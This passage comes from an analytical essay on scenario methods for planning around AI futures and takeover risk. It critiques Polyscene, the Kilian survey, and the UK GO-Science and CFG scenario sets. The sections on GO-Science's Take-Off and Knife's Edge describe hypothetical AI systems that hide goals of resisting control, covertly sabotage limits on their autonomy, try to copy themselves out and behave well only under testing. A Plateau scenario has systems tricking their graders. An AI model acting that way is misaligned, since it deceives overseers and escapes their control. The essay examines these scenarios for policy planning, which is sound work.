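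The random scores matter most for AI, where nobody can defend an exact score for the effect of rivalry on safety effort. They can reveal outcomes that are rare under the experts' central scores but common under other scores the experts would accept. Ross tried the approach on the decarbonisation data of Ross and Ross, and warns against treating such paths as forecasts or as a basis for policy on their own. The paths come from applying expert judgements step by step over time, and the share of runs that end in a given state is not the probability of that state.

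### Futures that a chain of events can reach

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, drop the requirement that a future be stable. Their program counts an end state only if a sequence of events can lead to it from the present. They point out that cross-impact balances and morphological analysis give an end state without showing how the world got there.

The analyst describes the present, lists the events that could happen, and states what each event requires and changes. The analyst also lists the actors and what each of them wants, the drivers that distinguish one future from another, the organisation's concerns, and the outcome it expects. A *budget* sets the maximum number of events. The program then searches every sequence within the budget and applies these tests:

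- **Consistency.** No two incompatible values may hold together at any point along the way.
- **Plausibility.** Each actor's moves must serve its aims or answer a move against it, and the events must connect into one story.
- **Relevance.** Something the organisation cares about must end up different.
- **Challenge.** The drivers must not all end as the organisation expected.

Many sequences can lead to the same end state, so the program keeps one for each distinct combination of drivers.

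Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972. The drivers are whether the oil producers' cartel holds together and whether the Middle East is at war, which gives four outcomes. The challenge test rules out the expected outcome, a united cartel and no war. With a limit of three events, the program finds two of the others. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importers' economy grows. The last outcome, a divided cartel and a war, takes four events, so the program doesn't reach it. The consistency test also rejects a path in which the cartel splits while its embargo is still in force, because a divided cartel could not enforce one.

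The main test covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The program set relations between them as of 1 January 2021 from a week of machine-coded news, supplemented by tables of alliances, borders and sanctions. The researchers gave it 65 types of event and a budget of five. The six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of wars. The program reached eight of these, and five pairs were at war in at least one of them. Three of those pairs (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States) had fought by 1 January 2026. The other two (Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States) had not, and neither had any of the ten remaining pairs.

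Most of the program's success in identifying the three wars came from its description of the present. Its starting data already rated seven of the 15 pairs of countries as tense or hostile, and all three wars came from those seven. The search then removed two of the seven, Russia–Israel and China–United States. Removing two at random would have kept all three wars 29 percent of the time, whereas picking five of the 15 pairs at random would have included all three only about 2 percent of the time. The researchers also chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened, and they present the exercise as an illustration.

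The second test concerned shipping routes, and its failures are more informative. For the Suez Canal, the program found the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023. It missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars and others halted European production for lack of parts. In the model, a stoppage requires a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which is more than five events. For the Panama Canal, the program correctly included a diversion but attributed it to a blockage instead of a drought. It also sent the ships around South America because the model has no railway, whereas Maersk moved its cargo across Panama by train.

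A larger event budget helps only with the first kind of failure. With seven events instead of five, the program reaches eleven combinations of wars instead of eight, including the Russia–Ukraine and Iran–United States wars together, which overlapped in June 2025. Even an unlimited budget would not add the railway. The budget also ignores how long events take, so a late delivery counts as much as an invasion.

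Polyscene and cross-impact balances therefore discard different futures. In the rivalry example, the calm world with a binding agreement is stable, but reaching it from an open race might take a dozen events, such as talks, inspections and ratification in several countries. An agreement signed during a race is unstable but only a few events away. A ministry worried about takeover should look first at unstable futures that are only a few events away. It could find them by running both methods and listing the end states that Polyscene reaches but the cross-impact rule rejects.

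For that to work, the ministry would have to list AI systems as actors with their own aims. If the model includes them only as developers' tools, no sequence of events can end in a takeover by the systems themselves, whatever the budget. The analyst would have to choose an aim, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring computing hardware, and the plausibility test would then allow only moves that serve it. With inner misalignment, nobody knows in advance what aim a system has learned, so the ministry would need a separate run for each aim it thinks possible.

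## Choosing a few scenarios from many, and the Kilian survey model

Cross-consistency assessment left the ministry with 44 takeover configurations, too many to plan with. Someone would have to write a story for each, and officials would have to remember which was which in a meeting. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, give three to five scenarios as typical, because people find it hard to compare many qualitatively different ones. The ministry therefore has to drop about forty configurations it has judged possible.

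Planners can avoid choosing among scenarios by looking at one parameter at a time. Hua and Belfield did this when they studied how well European Union competition law would work in different AI futures, because their parameters gave 486 combinations. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis points out that this approach misses effects that appear only in combination. For example, AGI in 20 years may look safer than AGI in five when timing is considered alone, but people might prefer the earlier date if it turns out to be easy to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. To see such effects, a planner has to examine whole configurations, and so needs a rule for choosing them.

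### Picking the most different set

One rule is to pick the configurations that differ most from one another. Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, propose this rule to avoid sets in which every scenario stays close to business as usual and sets that mix mild and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. They measured the diversity of the IPCC's emissions storylines and found that a more diverse set was possible. Methods by Tietje (2005) and Lord and colleagues (2016) also maximise the distances between the chosen configurations.

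The simplest distance between two configurations is the number of parameters on which they differ. The table below shows three of the 44 configurations. In the third, a training method leaks and many systems learn the same bad goal, a combination that none of the seven takeover stories covered.

| Configuration | Speed | Systems | Misalignment | Pressure | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
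| Brain in a box, outer | Jump | One | Outer | Unimportant | Intelligence explosion |
| What Failure Looks Like, part 1 | Incremental | Many | Outer | Needed | Gradual |
| Leaked training method | Jump | Many | Inner | Very high | Crisis |

Every pair here differs on four of the five parameters, and no set of three scenarios can average more. Each of the three parameters with two values can separate at most two of the three pairs, and each of the two parameters with three values can separate all three. The distances therefore add up to at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, or four per pair.

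Suppose the ministry replaced the leaked method with the inner version of the brain in a box. The distances between the three scenarios would be 1, 4 and 5. Their total, 10, is close to the maximum, but two of the scenarios would be almost the same. Planners should therefore maximise the smallest distance as well as the total.

The 44 configurations form 13,244 possible sets of three, and 32 of these reach a smallest distance of four. The 32 tie under the rule, so the ministry needs another criterion. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, also require that the scenarios expose weaknesses in the policies under discussion. The ministry could, for example, prefer sets that include a takeover its laboratory would fail to detect.

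A larger set of scenarios covers more possibilities, but its scenarios overlap more. Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) found this trade-off when they assessed six well-known sets in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*. In the takeover box, adding a fourth scenario lowers the smallest distance between any two scenarios from four to at most three, so at least one pair would share two or more of their five values.

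Counting differences also gives every parameter equal weight. Whether misalignment is outer or inner counts as much as whether one system takes over or many do. An analyst who splits one unknown into two parameters doubles its influence on which scenarios are chosen, perhaps without noticing.

Seeve and Vilkkumaa also object that the most distant configurations may leave out a value that participants thought important. The three in the table happen to include every value in the box. But the repaired box has a fourth point of no return, a decisive advantage built up without an explosion, and three configurations can't include four values of one parameter. Seeve and Vilkkumaa instead look for the smallest set that contains every value. Among sets of that size, they choose the one whose least consistent member is as consistent as possible.

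They measure consistency by averaging scores from −3 to +3 over all the pairs in a configuration, which can hide a contradiction. If nine of the ten pairs in a takeover configuration score +3 and one scores −3, the average is still 2.4, even though the configuration may be impossible. They also offer a stricter scale that scores an impossible pair as minus infinity, and the ministry should use it.

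### Grouping similar futures

Analysts who use clustering sort similar futures into groups, then take an example from each group or write a story about the group. Beath (2025) scores whole scenarios on seven dimensions, including economic feasibility and fairness between regions, and uses the groups to select contrasting examples.

A common technique is *k-means*. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the program places that many centre points among the data. It assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The program produces the chosen number of groups even if the data form one continuous cloud.

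*Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) compared clustering with direct optimisation on Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. The scenario sets chosen by optimisation were more diverse, plausible and comprehensive than those from clustering or scenario matrices. This is not very surprising, because the researchers designed their method to maximise those three qualities. They also had a simulation that could generate as many futures as they wanted, and nobody has one for AI takeover.

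Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki (2025) say in *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions* that there are no widely established criteria for choosing the final scenarios. They treat each uncertainty as a bell curve and pick scenarios along the directions in which the uncertainties vary most together. If AI capability and adoption have a correlation of 0.8, the main direction runs from weak, little-used AI to strong, widely used AI. Capable AI that few people use lies off that line, so a planner who used only the main direction would miss it.

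### How the Kilian study worked

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the main morphological study of AI futures, relies on clustering. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, of the US National Intelligence University, published it in the journal *Futures* in 2023. They wanted to cover far more unknowns than a two-by-two matrix can hold, and to replace the usual workshop with a survey because experts disagree so widely about AI.

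They chose 14 parameters, shown here with the number of values in their results table:

| Group | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Technology | Capability (4), takeoff (4), diffusion (3), technical paradigm (3), accelerant (3), timeline (3) |
| Society | Race dynamics (4), dominant risk (3), technical safety risk (3) |
| Control | Leading actor (4), region (3), safety technique (3), international governance (3), corporate governance (3) |

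The researchers sent the survey to universities, AI companies, organisations that study existential risk, and analysts of emerging technology, some of them in defence and intelligence. They also recruited through AI alignment forums and conferences. Respondents rated each value separately for likelihood and for impact on society and security. The researchers received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, because many people found impact harder to judge.

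The study then went through these steps:

1. Average the responses to get one impact score and one likelihood score for each value.
2. Pair each value with the values of other parameters, and average the two values' scores to get scores for the pair.
3. Calculate correlations among the parameters and values, and map the strongest as a network.
4. Sort the pairs into four groups with k-means.
5. Assign each value to one of the groups and write a story for each.

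These are some of the scores:

| Value | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| AI arms race between countries | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| AI systems that seek power | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Advanced AI confined to one laboratory or programme | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Leading companies in several countries at a similar level | 0.56 | 0.66 |
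| Advanced AI in over 40 years | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Slow takeoff | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| AI companies agree on outside safety standards | 0.12 | 0.49 |

"Impact" here means something close to danger. *AI Alternative Futures*, the call for respondents, asked people to rank values from greatest potential benefit to greatest potential harm, which is why an agreement on safety standards scores only 0.12 even though it would matter a great deal.

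The averages can also hide disagreement. A likelihood of 0.45 for fast takeoff could mean that everyone thought it moderately likely, or that half thought it very likely and half dismissed it. Self-described beginners gave widely varying scores, while intermediates and experts stayed closer to the middle. Kilian and colleagues attribute the difference to experience. But people who have seen many predictions fail may also choose middling scores because they are safe, so such scores are weak evidence that the experts were closer to the truth.

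### The four futures

| Future | Takeoff | Who has advanced AI | Arrival | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow | Widely available | After 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Moderate | Large companies in several countries | 2042 to 2062 | Technology outruns institutions |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Unexpected | Networks of interacting agents | 2042 to 2062 | Misaligned goals, runaway networks |
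| Emergence | Fast | One company or state programme outside the West | Before 2042 | Power-seeking, inner misalignment |

In *Balancing Act*, countries turn inward after the COVID-19 pandemic, the big technology firms lose their dominance, and networks of scientists look for a new approach to AI. In *Accelerating Change*, which Kilian and colleagues consider one of the more plausible futures, companies grow more powerful than states. *Shadow Intelligent Networks* follows Eric Drexler's idea that advanced AI may arrive as many specialised services instead of one general agent. In *Emergence*, an arms race leads governments to work with AI companies or nationalise them, and then a better way of using existing hardware produces a sudden leap. The researchers rate this scenario the least likely and the most dangerous.

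*Shadow Intelligent Networks* deserves more concern than its scores alone would justify. Its central value, an "AI ecology" of interacting systems, has an impact of only 0.32, and the scenario describes systems of low capability. Yet by the survey's own definition, such an ecology develops human and superhuman abilities. Several of the takeover stories involve many gradually improving systems, so a ministry that ranked futures by these scores could put a plausible route to takeover near the bottom of its list.

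The dates are 2022 estimates, and more recent forecasts are much earlier, at about 2033 on Metaculus in early 2026 and probably 2027 from the AI Futures Project that November. These forecasts use different milestones from the survey, whose milestone is AI that can complete most human cognitive tasks, but both imply a date well before 2042. If they are right, three of the four futures are dated too late.

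Only *Emergence* has an early date, and it combines that date with a fast takeoff and a single secretive developer outside the West. A planner in late 2026 might expect advanced AI soon, with several companies reaching it at about the same time. None of the four scenarios describes that combination.

### Averages, probabilities and contradictions

Kilian and colleagues illustrate pair scoring with AGI, which has a likelihood of 0.51, and a competitive takeoff, which has 0.55. The pair's score is the average, 0.53. If these likelihoods were probabilities, the chance of both occurring could not exceed 0.51, because every future with both includes AGI. It would be 0.28 if the two were independent, and it could be as low as 0.06.

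The error grows with the length of the story. *Emergence* includes a fast takeoff (0.45), AI confined to one programme (0.38) and arrival in under 20 years (0.42), which average about 0.42. If these were independent probabilities, the chance of all three would be about 7 percent. They probably support one another, so the true chance would be higher, but no more than 38 percent. Adding a detail to a story can raise the average but can never make the story more probable.

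The researchers could reply that the scores were never probabilities. In their call for respondents, they asked people to rank values by plausibility, which supports this reply. The likelihoods for the three timelines add up to 1.51, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive dates can't exceed 1 in total. The definitions also overlap, because "under 20 years" runs to 2040 while "20 to 40 years" starts in 2035. But if the scores are rankings, the researchers should not describe the middle timeline as having a likelihood of "66 percent". Dividing each score by 1.51, which gives 28, 44 and 28 percent, doesn't turn rankings into probabilities either.

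Averaging also fails to measure plausibility. The survey defines low capability as AI that stays about as capable as it was in 2022, and fast takeoff as a leap from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. These contradict each other, yet the pair gets a likelihood of 0.36, higher than the 0.30 for low capability and slow takeoff, which fit together.

This happens because Kilian and colleagues calculated the pair scores from ratings of single values, whereas Ritchey's groups judge pairs directly. The pair scores therefore contain no new information about which values are compatible.

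### What the clusters group together

The k-means step has the same weakness. It groups pairs with similar scores, but two developments can be equally dangerous and equally likely without being related.

*Accelerating Change* shows the effect. Its driving force is "embodiment", meaning that AI improves rapidly because it gains a real or simulated body or a new kind of data. Embodiment scores 0.47 for impact and 0.54 for likelihood, and a competitive takeoff scores 0.50 and 0.55. These similar scores probably explain why the two ended up in the same future. The researchers acknowledge that several of this future's values are less intuitive together, and welcome the unusual combinations that result. An unusual combination is valuable if someone has checked that it could happen, but this one may result only from similar scores.

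The study describes the takeoff in *Accelerating Change* as uncontrolled in one passage and competitive in another, although these are different values of the same parameter. Assessing whole configurations would have required choosing one value.

The network analysis is a better clue to which values belong together. Using the correlations, Kilian and colleagues found two communities of values. One, which is close to *Emergence*, includes fast takeoff, an arms race, weak international governance, AI in under 20 years and AI confined to one programme. The other includes cooperation, strong governance, a timeline of over 40 years and widely available AI. If the correlations came from individual answers, these communities would show which beliefs the same people tend to hold, though experts' beliefs may not match the world.

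### Counts and correlations that don't add up

The text refers to 47 values, but the results table and the definitions of the 14 parameters contain 46. The stated number of configurations, 15,116,544, is correct for 46, since four parameters have four values and ten have three (4⁴ × 3¹⁰).

Pairing the 46 values across different parameters gives 981 pairs, but the study reports 1,120 even after removing redundant and inconsistent ones. A likely explanation is that the study counted an extra parameter. The survey also defines three "superintelligence scenarios", which are missing from the results table but seem to appear in the network analysis. Adding them as a fifteenth parameter gives 1,119 pairs, one short of the reported figure.

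If that explanation is right, the consistency assessment removed only pairs of values from the same parameter, so the combination of low capability and fast takeoff stayed in the data.

The researchers report correlations of 0.994 between dominant risk and technical risk, 0.993 between race dynamics and the leading actor, 0.993 between timeline and the leading actor, and 0.991 between race dynamics and safety technique. They do not say how many observations each correlation is based on, which makes the figures hard to interpret.

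If the correlations were calculated across respondents, a value of 0.99 would mean that people's average answers on one parameter almost perfectly predicted their average answers on another. That would be very unusual for opinions about AI, especially because each average combines opposing values, such as arrival in under 20 years and in over 40.

If they compared summary scores, there may have been too few data points for a high correlation to mean much. With two points, any correlation is exactly 1 or −1. With three unrelated points drawn from bell curves, the chance of a correlation above 0.99 is arccos(0.99)/π, or about 4.5 percent. Fourteen parameters form 91 pairs, so chance alone would produce about four such correlations, which is how many the study reports.

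If the study calculated its correlations from the pair averages, the high ones could be an artefact. The average of AGI and a third value rises with the third value's score, and so does the average of fast takeoff and the same third value. Across many third values, the two sets of averages would therefore correlate perfectly, whatever respondents thought. This can't be the whole explanation, because the study also reports strong negative correlations, such as −0.9 between accelerant and international governance.

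### Stated limits and how to repair the model

Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that experts have a poor record of predicting technology and are prone to biases such as overrating recent events. They also acknowledge that some parameters depend on others and that not all values are mutually exclusive, which troubled some participants. They told respondents to rate each value independently and planned to deal with the connections later. They say they are exploring plausible futures, not predicting a path. In the comments on *AI Alternative Futures*, the survey's author calls the survey "rather ambiguous" and a lesson in how not to design one, and regrets having little time to revise it.

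In an assessment for Convergence Analysis, Katzke credits the study with reducing a huge number of combinations to a few that people can reason about, and says this works because the method treats some combinations as plausible and others as not. Katzke also points out that those judgements rest on expert forecasts, so the four futures are only as predictive as the forecasts. That criticism is sound, but Katzke gives the method too much credit. Averaging and clustering can't tell plausible combinations from implausible ones, so the four futures would still be doubtful even if every expert had rated every value correctly.

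The survey is most useful for its list of parameters and its scores for individual values. An arms race and power-seeking AI both scored high on danger and likelihood, which is a reason to study them whatever one thinks of the clusters. The list also includes international and corporate governance, which the takeover box lacks.

A ministry could turn the list into a working model. At a minute per judgement, a panel could assess all 981 pairs in about two working days. If it ruled out 5 percent of the pairs and the exclusions were independent, about 140,000 of the 15 million configurations would remain. Overlapping exclusions would leave more. The ministry could then look for the smallest set of consistent scenarios that includes every value. That set needs at least four scenarios because the longest lists have four values. The ministry could also require that one scenario combine an early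 date with several developers at a similar level.

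## Two policy exercises: the UK government and the Centre for Future Generations

Kilian and colleagues had about 15 million configurations, far too many for a reader to retrace, but two policy teams used morphological boxes small enough to recount by hand. Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, began with 32 combinations, and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, began with 512. Each ended with five scenarios, and in both cases the consistency checks contributed less to the narrowing than the method's name suggests.

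### The British set of 2023

GO-Science built its first set of scenarios quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. It consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government for *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which it finished in January 2024 and released 15 months later.

GO-Science started with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, how open access to it is, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each, it described two extremes for 2030. Low capability meant systems that respond to prompts under human oversight, and high capability meant an early AGI that sets its own goals. GO-Science calls these extremes unrealistically binary, and it restored detail at the end by scoring the finished scenarios from 1 to 5.

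Five uncertainties with two extremes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested all 40 pairs of extremes from different uncertainties and dropped the combinations it found particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted, and the resulting five scenarios were meant to be diverse and interesting.

The method chapter does not list the excluded pairs, and readers cannot work them out from the fact that 13 combinations remain. If the team excluded only pairs, it must have excluded at least four, since no set of three leaves exactly 13 combinations, and 1,920 different sets of four that link the five uncertainties in a chain would leave that number.

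GO-Science published which extremes its workshop experts thought fitted together best: high capability with controlled access, and low capability with open access. Yet one of the final scenarios, *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, scores 5 on both capability and openness. In it, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents, and the big laboratories need a few weeks to catch up. The team was right to keep this scenario, because a combination can be less natural than its alternatives and still be possible.

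The vote is harder to defend. Thirteen scenarios can be combined into 1,287 different sets of five, and voters who judge scenarios one at a time can't see how diverse a set is. None of the five winners scores above 3 on global cooperation, so ministries had no scenario for testing how their plans would fare if countries agreed on common rules.

GO-Science also deliberately left out largely favourable futures. It wanted scenarios that would challenge policy, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action, which the scenarios exclude so that officials can test their own ideas in them. This is sensible for a stress test, but a reader who sees only the five scenarios could wrongly conclude that favourable futures were left out because they were implausible.

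### What changed in 2026

In June 2026 the team released an update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (GO-Science, 2026), which uses six uncertainties and five-point scales. The table lists each new scenario under the old one that GO-Science names as its closest match. *Augmented Growth* has no match and replaces *Unpredictable Advanced AI*.

| Scenario | Capability | Open access | Safety | Use | Job displacement | Cooperation |
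|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints (2023) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | | 3 |
| Slow Burn (2026) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AI Wild West (2023) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | | 2 |
| Open Frontier (2026) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce (2023) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | | 1 |
| Transformation Economy (2026) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (2023) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | | 2 |
| Take-Off (2026) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
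| Unpredictable Advanced AI (2023) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | | 1 |
| Augmented Growth (2026) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The 2023 and 2026 scenario sets score capability on different scales. The lowest score in 2023 described systems that respond only when prompted, whereas in 2026 it describes systems that automate many digital tasks and are substantially more capable than anything on the market at the time. The fall from 3 to 1 between *AI Wild West* and *Open Frontier* therefore doesn't mean weaker AI. GO-Science lowered the score because the new scenario represents a slowdown. The access score for *Slow Burn* is inconsistent, at 2 in the comparison annex and 3 in the scenario itself.

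The new sixth uncertainty is labour displacement. In 2023 the effect of AI on jobs was part of "use", but the team separated the two after comments from peer reviewers, so that the scores would not confuse how widely people use AI with its effect on employment. *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, for example, originally scored only 3 for use. GO-Science raised this to 5 in its successor because so many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread.

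Separate scales for adoption and displacement let the set show a difference that the old one would have hidden. *Augmented Growth* and *Take-Off* both score 4 on adoption. In *Augmented Growth*, displacement scores 2 because law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and firms expand output instead of cutting staff. In *Take-Off*, it scores 5 because most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of those replaced find new work. High adoption therefore doesn't determine how many workers are displaced. AI can't displace many workers if few firms use it, although GO-Science adds that patchy adoption could still do serious damage in some sectors.

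### Was the 2026 set generated afresh?

GO-Science says that the new scenarios use the same methodology as the old, but its account suggests that the team revised the 2023 set rather than generating a new one. It describes the 32 combinations, the shortlist of 13 and the vote as the history of the 2023 set, and reports no new count, elimination or vote. It reports that the team reviewed the uncertainties, redrew the axes, rewrote the evidence and the stories, and held more workshops. Four of the five new scenarios have a clear predecessor in the 2023 set. The team added the fifth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

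A fresh start would have taken little time. Six uncertainties with two extremes each give 64 combinations and 60 pairs, and assessing the pairs would take an hour at a minute each. Using all five points on every scale gives 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs, which would take a little over six hours.

It might also have changed the result, because at least one pairwise judgement shifted. In 2023 the experts thought low capability fitted best with less safe AI, since misuse could still grow and many weaker systems would be hard to regulate. The 2026 annex pairs low capability with higher security, but its comment that misuse could still grow supports the 2023 view. The two low-capability scenarios cover both pairings, with security at 4 in *Slow Burn* and 2 in *Open Frontier*.

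The revision also left no scenario that combines the most capable AI with either open access or low use. GO-Science folded *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, which had both, into the successor of *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge* because the two overlapped. Both do raise the danger of AI that does not do what people intend, but their scores differ by a total of 11 points, the second-largest gap between any two scenarios in the 2023 set. (The smallest gap, 5 points, separates *Unpredictable Advanced AI* from *AI Wild West*, and also *AI Disrupts the Workforce* from *Knife's Edge*.) The merged scenario kept the misalignment but not the open access or the low use.

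This is one reason why the new set has no scenario in which AI is capable but little used. The other is an assumption that GO-Science includes in its list of limitations. It generally expects higher capability to bring higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. Every 2026 scenario with a capability score of 3 or more scores at least 4 on adoption. GO-Science concedes that adoption could stay low despite high capability if access were tightly restricted, or if organisational, legal or cultural barriers persisted, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs.

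Its higher-adoption scenarios also depend on several conditions, any of which could fail. Investment in computing has to keep accelerating, running an AI has to become much cheaper than paying a person, and some firms have to be willing to adopt AI before their competitors and accept the legal risk. If any of these weakens, the result is a country with highly capable AI and a mostly unchanged economy. *Take-Off* includes a little of this, since the US government keeps the leading systems to itself for months before allies and then the public get them. But the scenario gives officials no practice in noticing a leap in AI capabilities that happens almost entirely out of public view.

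### Concealed goals in Take-Off

*Take-Off* is the British scenario closest to an AI takeover. Automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement, and from 2029 the leading American system outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task. During training it has developed goals of resisting control and gaining influence, which nobody intended and its operators don't know about. This is inner misalignment. Because China is close behind in the race, officials dismiss safety concerns and give the system control of critical infrastructure.

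From then on, the system covertly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix seems to work. Its internal reasoning has become too opaque for anyone to check. Managers approve recommendations they barely understand, which gives the system still more freedom to act. In the outlook to 2040, it might attack infrastructure or manipulate powerful people to keep its position, and in the most extreme case it threatens human existence.

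The 2023 set had not gone quite this far. In *Knife's Edge*, a system that its maker calls AGI passes every agreed check, but the evaluators can't tell whether it is safe or has recognised that they are testing it. GO-Science left the question open and scored safety at 4. It treated recursive self-improvement leading to superintelligence as a "wildcard", possible by 2030 but not likely. Less than three years later, one of the five main scenarios was similar to this wildcard and had a safety score of 1.

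Those two scores may describe the same evidence. An official living in *Take-Off* would see a system that passes its tests, a few odd incidents and some successful repairs, and would probably score it 4. Only the narrator knows that the correct score is 1. A single security scale can't record this difference, and it also has to cover misuse by criminals and hostile states, against which the leading systems in *Take-Off* are rather well protected. A planner who cares about takeover should use two parameters, one for how well systems behave under testing and one for whether they have the goals their developers intended. The box then includes the dangerous combination of good test behaviour and unintended goals, whether or not a writer thinks of it while drafting the "low security" story.

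*Take-Off* is the only scenario in the set at the highest level of capability. GO-Science reasons that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, which makes fast progress with secure systems less likely. But without a scenario that combines the two, officials can't tell which of their problems in *Take-Off* come from the speed of progress and which from the system's hidden goals. For example, a tax system that collapses when half the displaced workers find no job would also collapse if the AI were perfectly obedient.

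### The Centre for Future Generations: 25 parameters to nine

The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. The team listed 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, such as where to direct billions in investment. It then kept nine that it judged reasonably independent of one another. It dropped the others either as "upstream", meaning causes that act through the nine, or as "downstream", meaning consequences of them. (The published tables name ten upstream and three downstream parameters, so three of the 25 are unaccounted for.)

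Every remaining parameter takes the value yes or no:

| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably completes common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools are enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
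| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even where people can't judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| Escalating rivalry | The American and Chinese governments both run huge projects to win a decisive advantage |
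| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the most powerful models |

These definitions are the best feature of the exercise. A prediction of "at least a year ahead" can turn out to be wrong, and people can argue about whether it has happened, which is hard with "concentrated development".

CFG's sorting of factors into causes and consequences is more debatable. It dropped the number of people using AI and the number losing their jobs because both follow largely from what the systems can do and who controls them. GO-Science devotes a third of its uncertainties to these two subjects. CFG's box has no parameter that could express a future in which AI is capable but few people use it. Some of the causes CFG dropped also reappear in its scenario narratives. It removed a Chinese move against Taiwan from the box as "upstream",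 but an invasion of Taiwan drives the ending called *Hot War*.

### Four exclusions

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team looked at pairs and triples of values and discarded whatever it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, adding that a single case often had more than one of these faults. It published four exclusions:

| Removed combination | CFG's reason | Ground |
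|---|---|---|
| No automated research, no scalable alignment | Alignment is less critical when AI is less capable | Irrelevant |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | Both can't be true while companies lead development | Partly inconsistent, partly implausible |
| Powerful open-weight models, no large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more for policy | Irrelevant |
| Escalating rivalry, no automated research | Governments would not race without exponential gains | Implausible |

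Together these leave 210 combinations. Five of the eight combinations of automated research, alignment and rivalry remain, as do seven of the eight for front-runner, US lead and agreement, and three of the four for open weights and guardrails. Both values of useful agents also remain, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. The labels in the last column are an interpretation of CFG's reasons, which CFG did not label.

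**Automated research and alignment.** Taken literally, CFG's filter excludes every world in which AI research isn't automated and alignment is unsolved. CFG argues that AI is less likely to become highly capable and agentic if it can't automate AI research, so misalignment is a smaller risk. That is a reason to pay less attention to alignment in such worlds, but it doesn't make them impossible. The filter would exclude the world as it was in early 2025, when AI could not speed up the whole of AI research threefold and nobody had a method for aligning systems whose work people can't judge.

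Leaving alignment blank whenever there is no automated research fixes this. Two worlds that differ only in their alignment value then become one, and the total is still 210. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) seems to have done this in *The future of AI*. In its *Plateau* scenario, AI progress stalls while systems learn to trick the software that grades them, and nobody finds a general solution, which is hard to describe as scalable alignment.

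Even the milder claim, that alignment matters little at this level, is open to doubt. In GO-Science's *Open Frontier* scenario, AI speeds up research without fully automating it, yet rogue systems have gathered resources and evaded shutdown. This speed-up may or may not pass CFG's threefold threshold, but it is far short of a take-off.

The parameter table defines a narrow US lead as less than one year, but the text that explains the exclusion defines it as *at least* one year. The exclusion makes no sense under the second definition. An American front-runner would necessarily put the United States a year ahead of China, so the exclusion would remove exactly the worlds where that happens without a treaty.

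Under the table's definition, the exclusion is partly justified. If the front-runner is American, it is at least a year ahead of every Chinese developer, which contradicts a narrow US lead. If the front-runner is Chinese, the leading American developer is behind, and therefore less than a year ahead, so the combination is consistent. It is also consistent if a third country's project leads. The exclusion therefore removes a contradiction but also an important possibility, that a Chinese developer is far in front with no treaty. CFG does limit its claim to how things stand "at the moment". A parameter that named the leader (American, Chinese, other or none) would let a panel exclude only the contradiction and debate the other cases.

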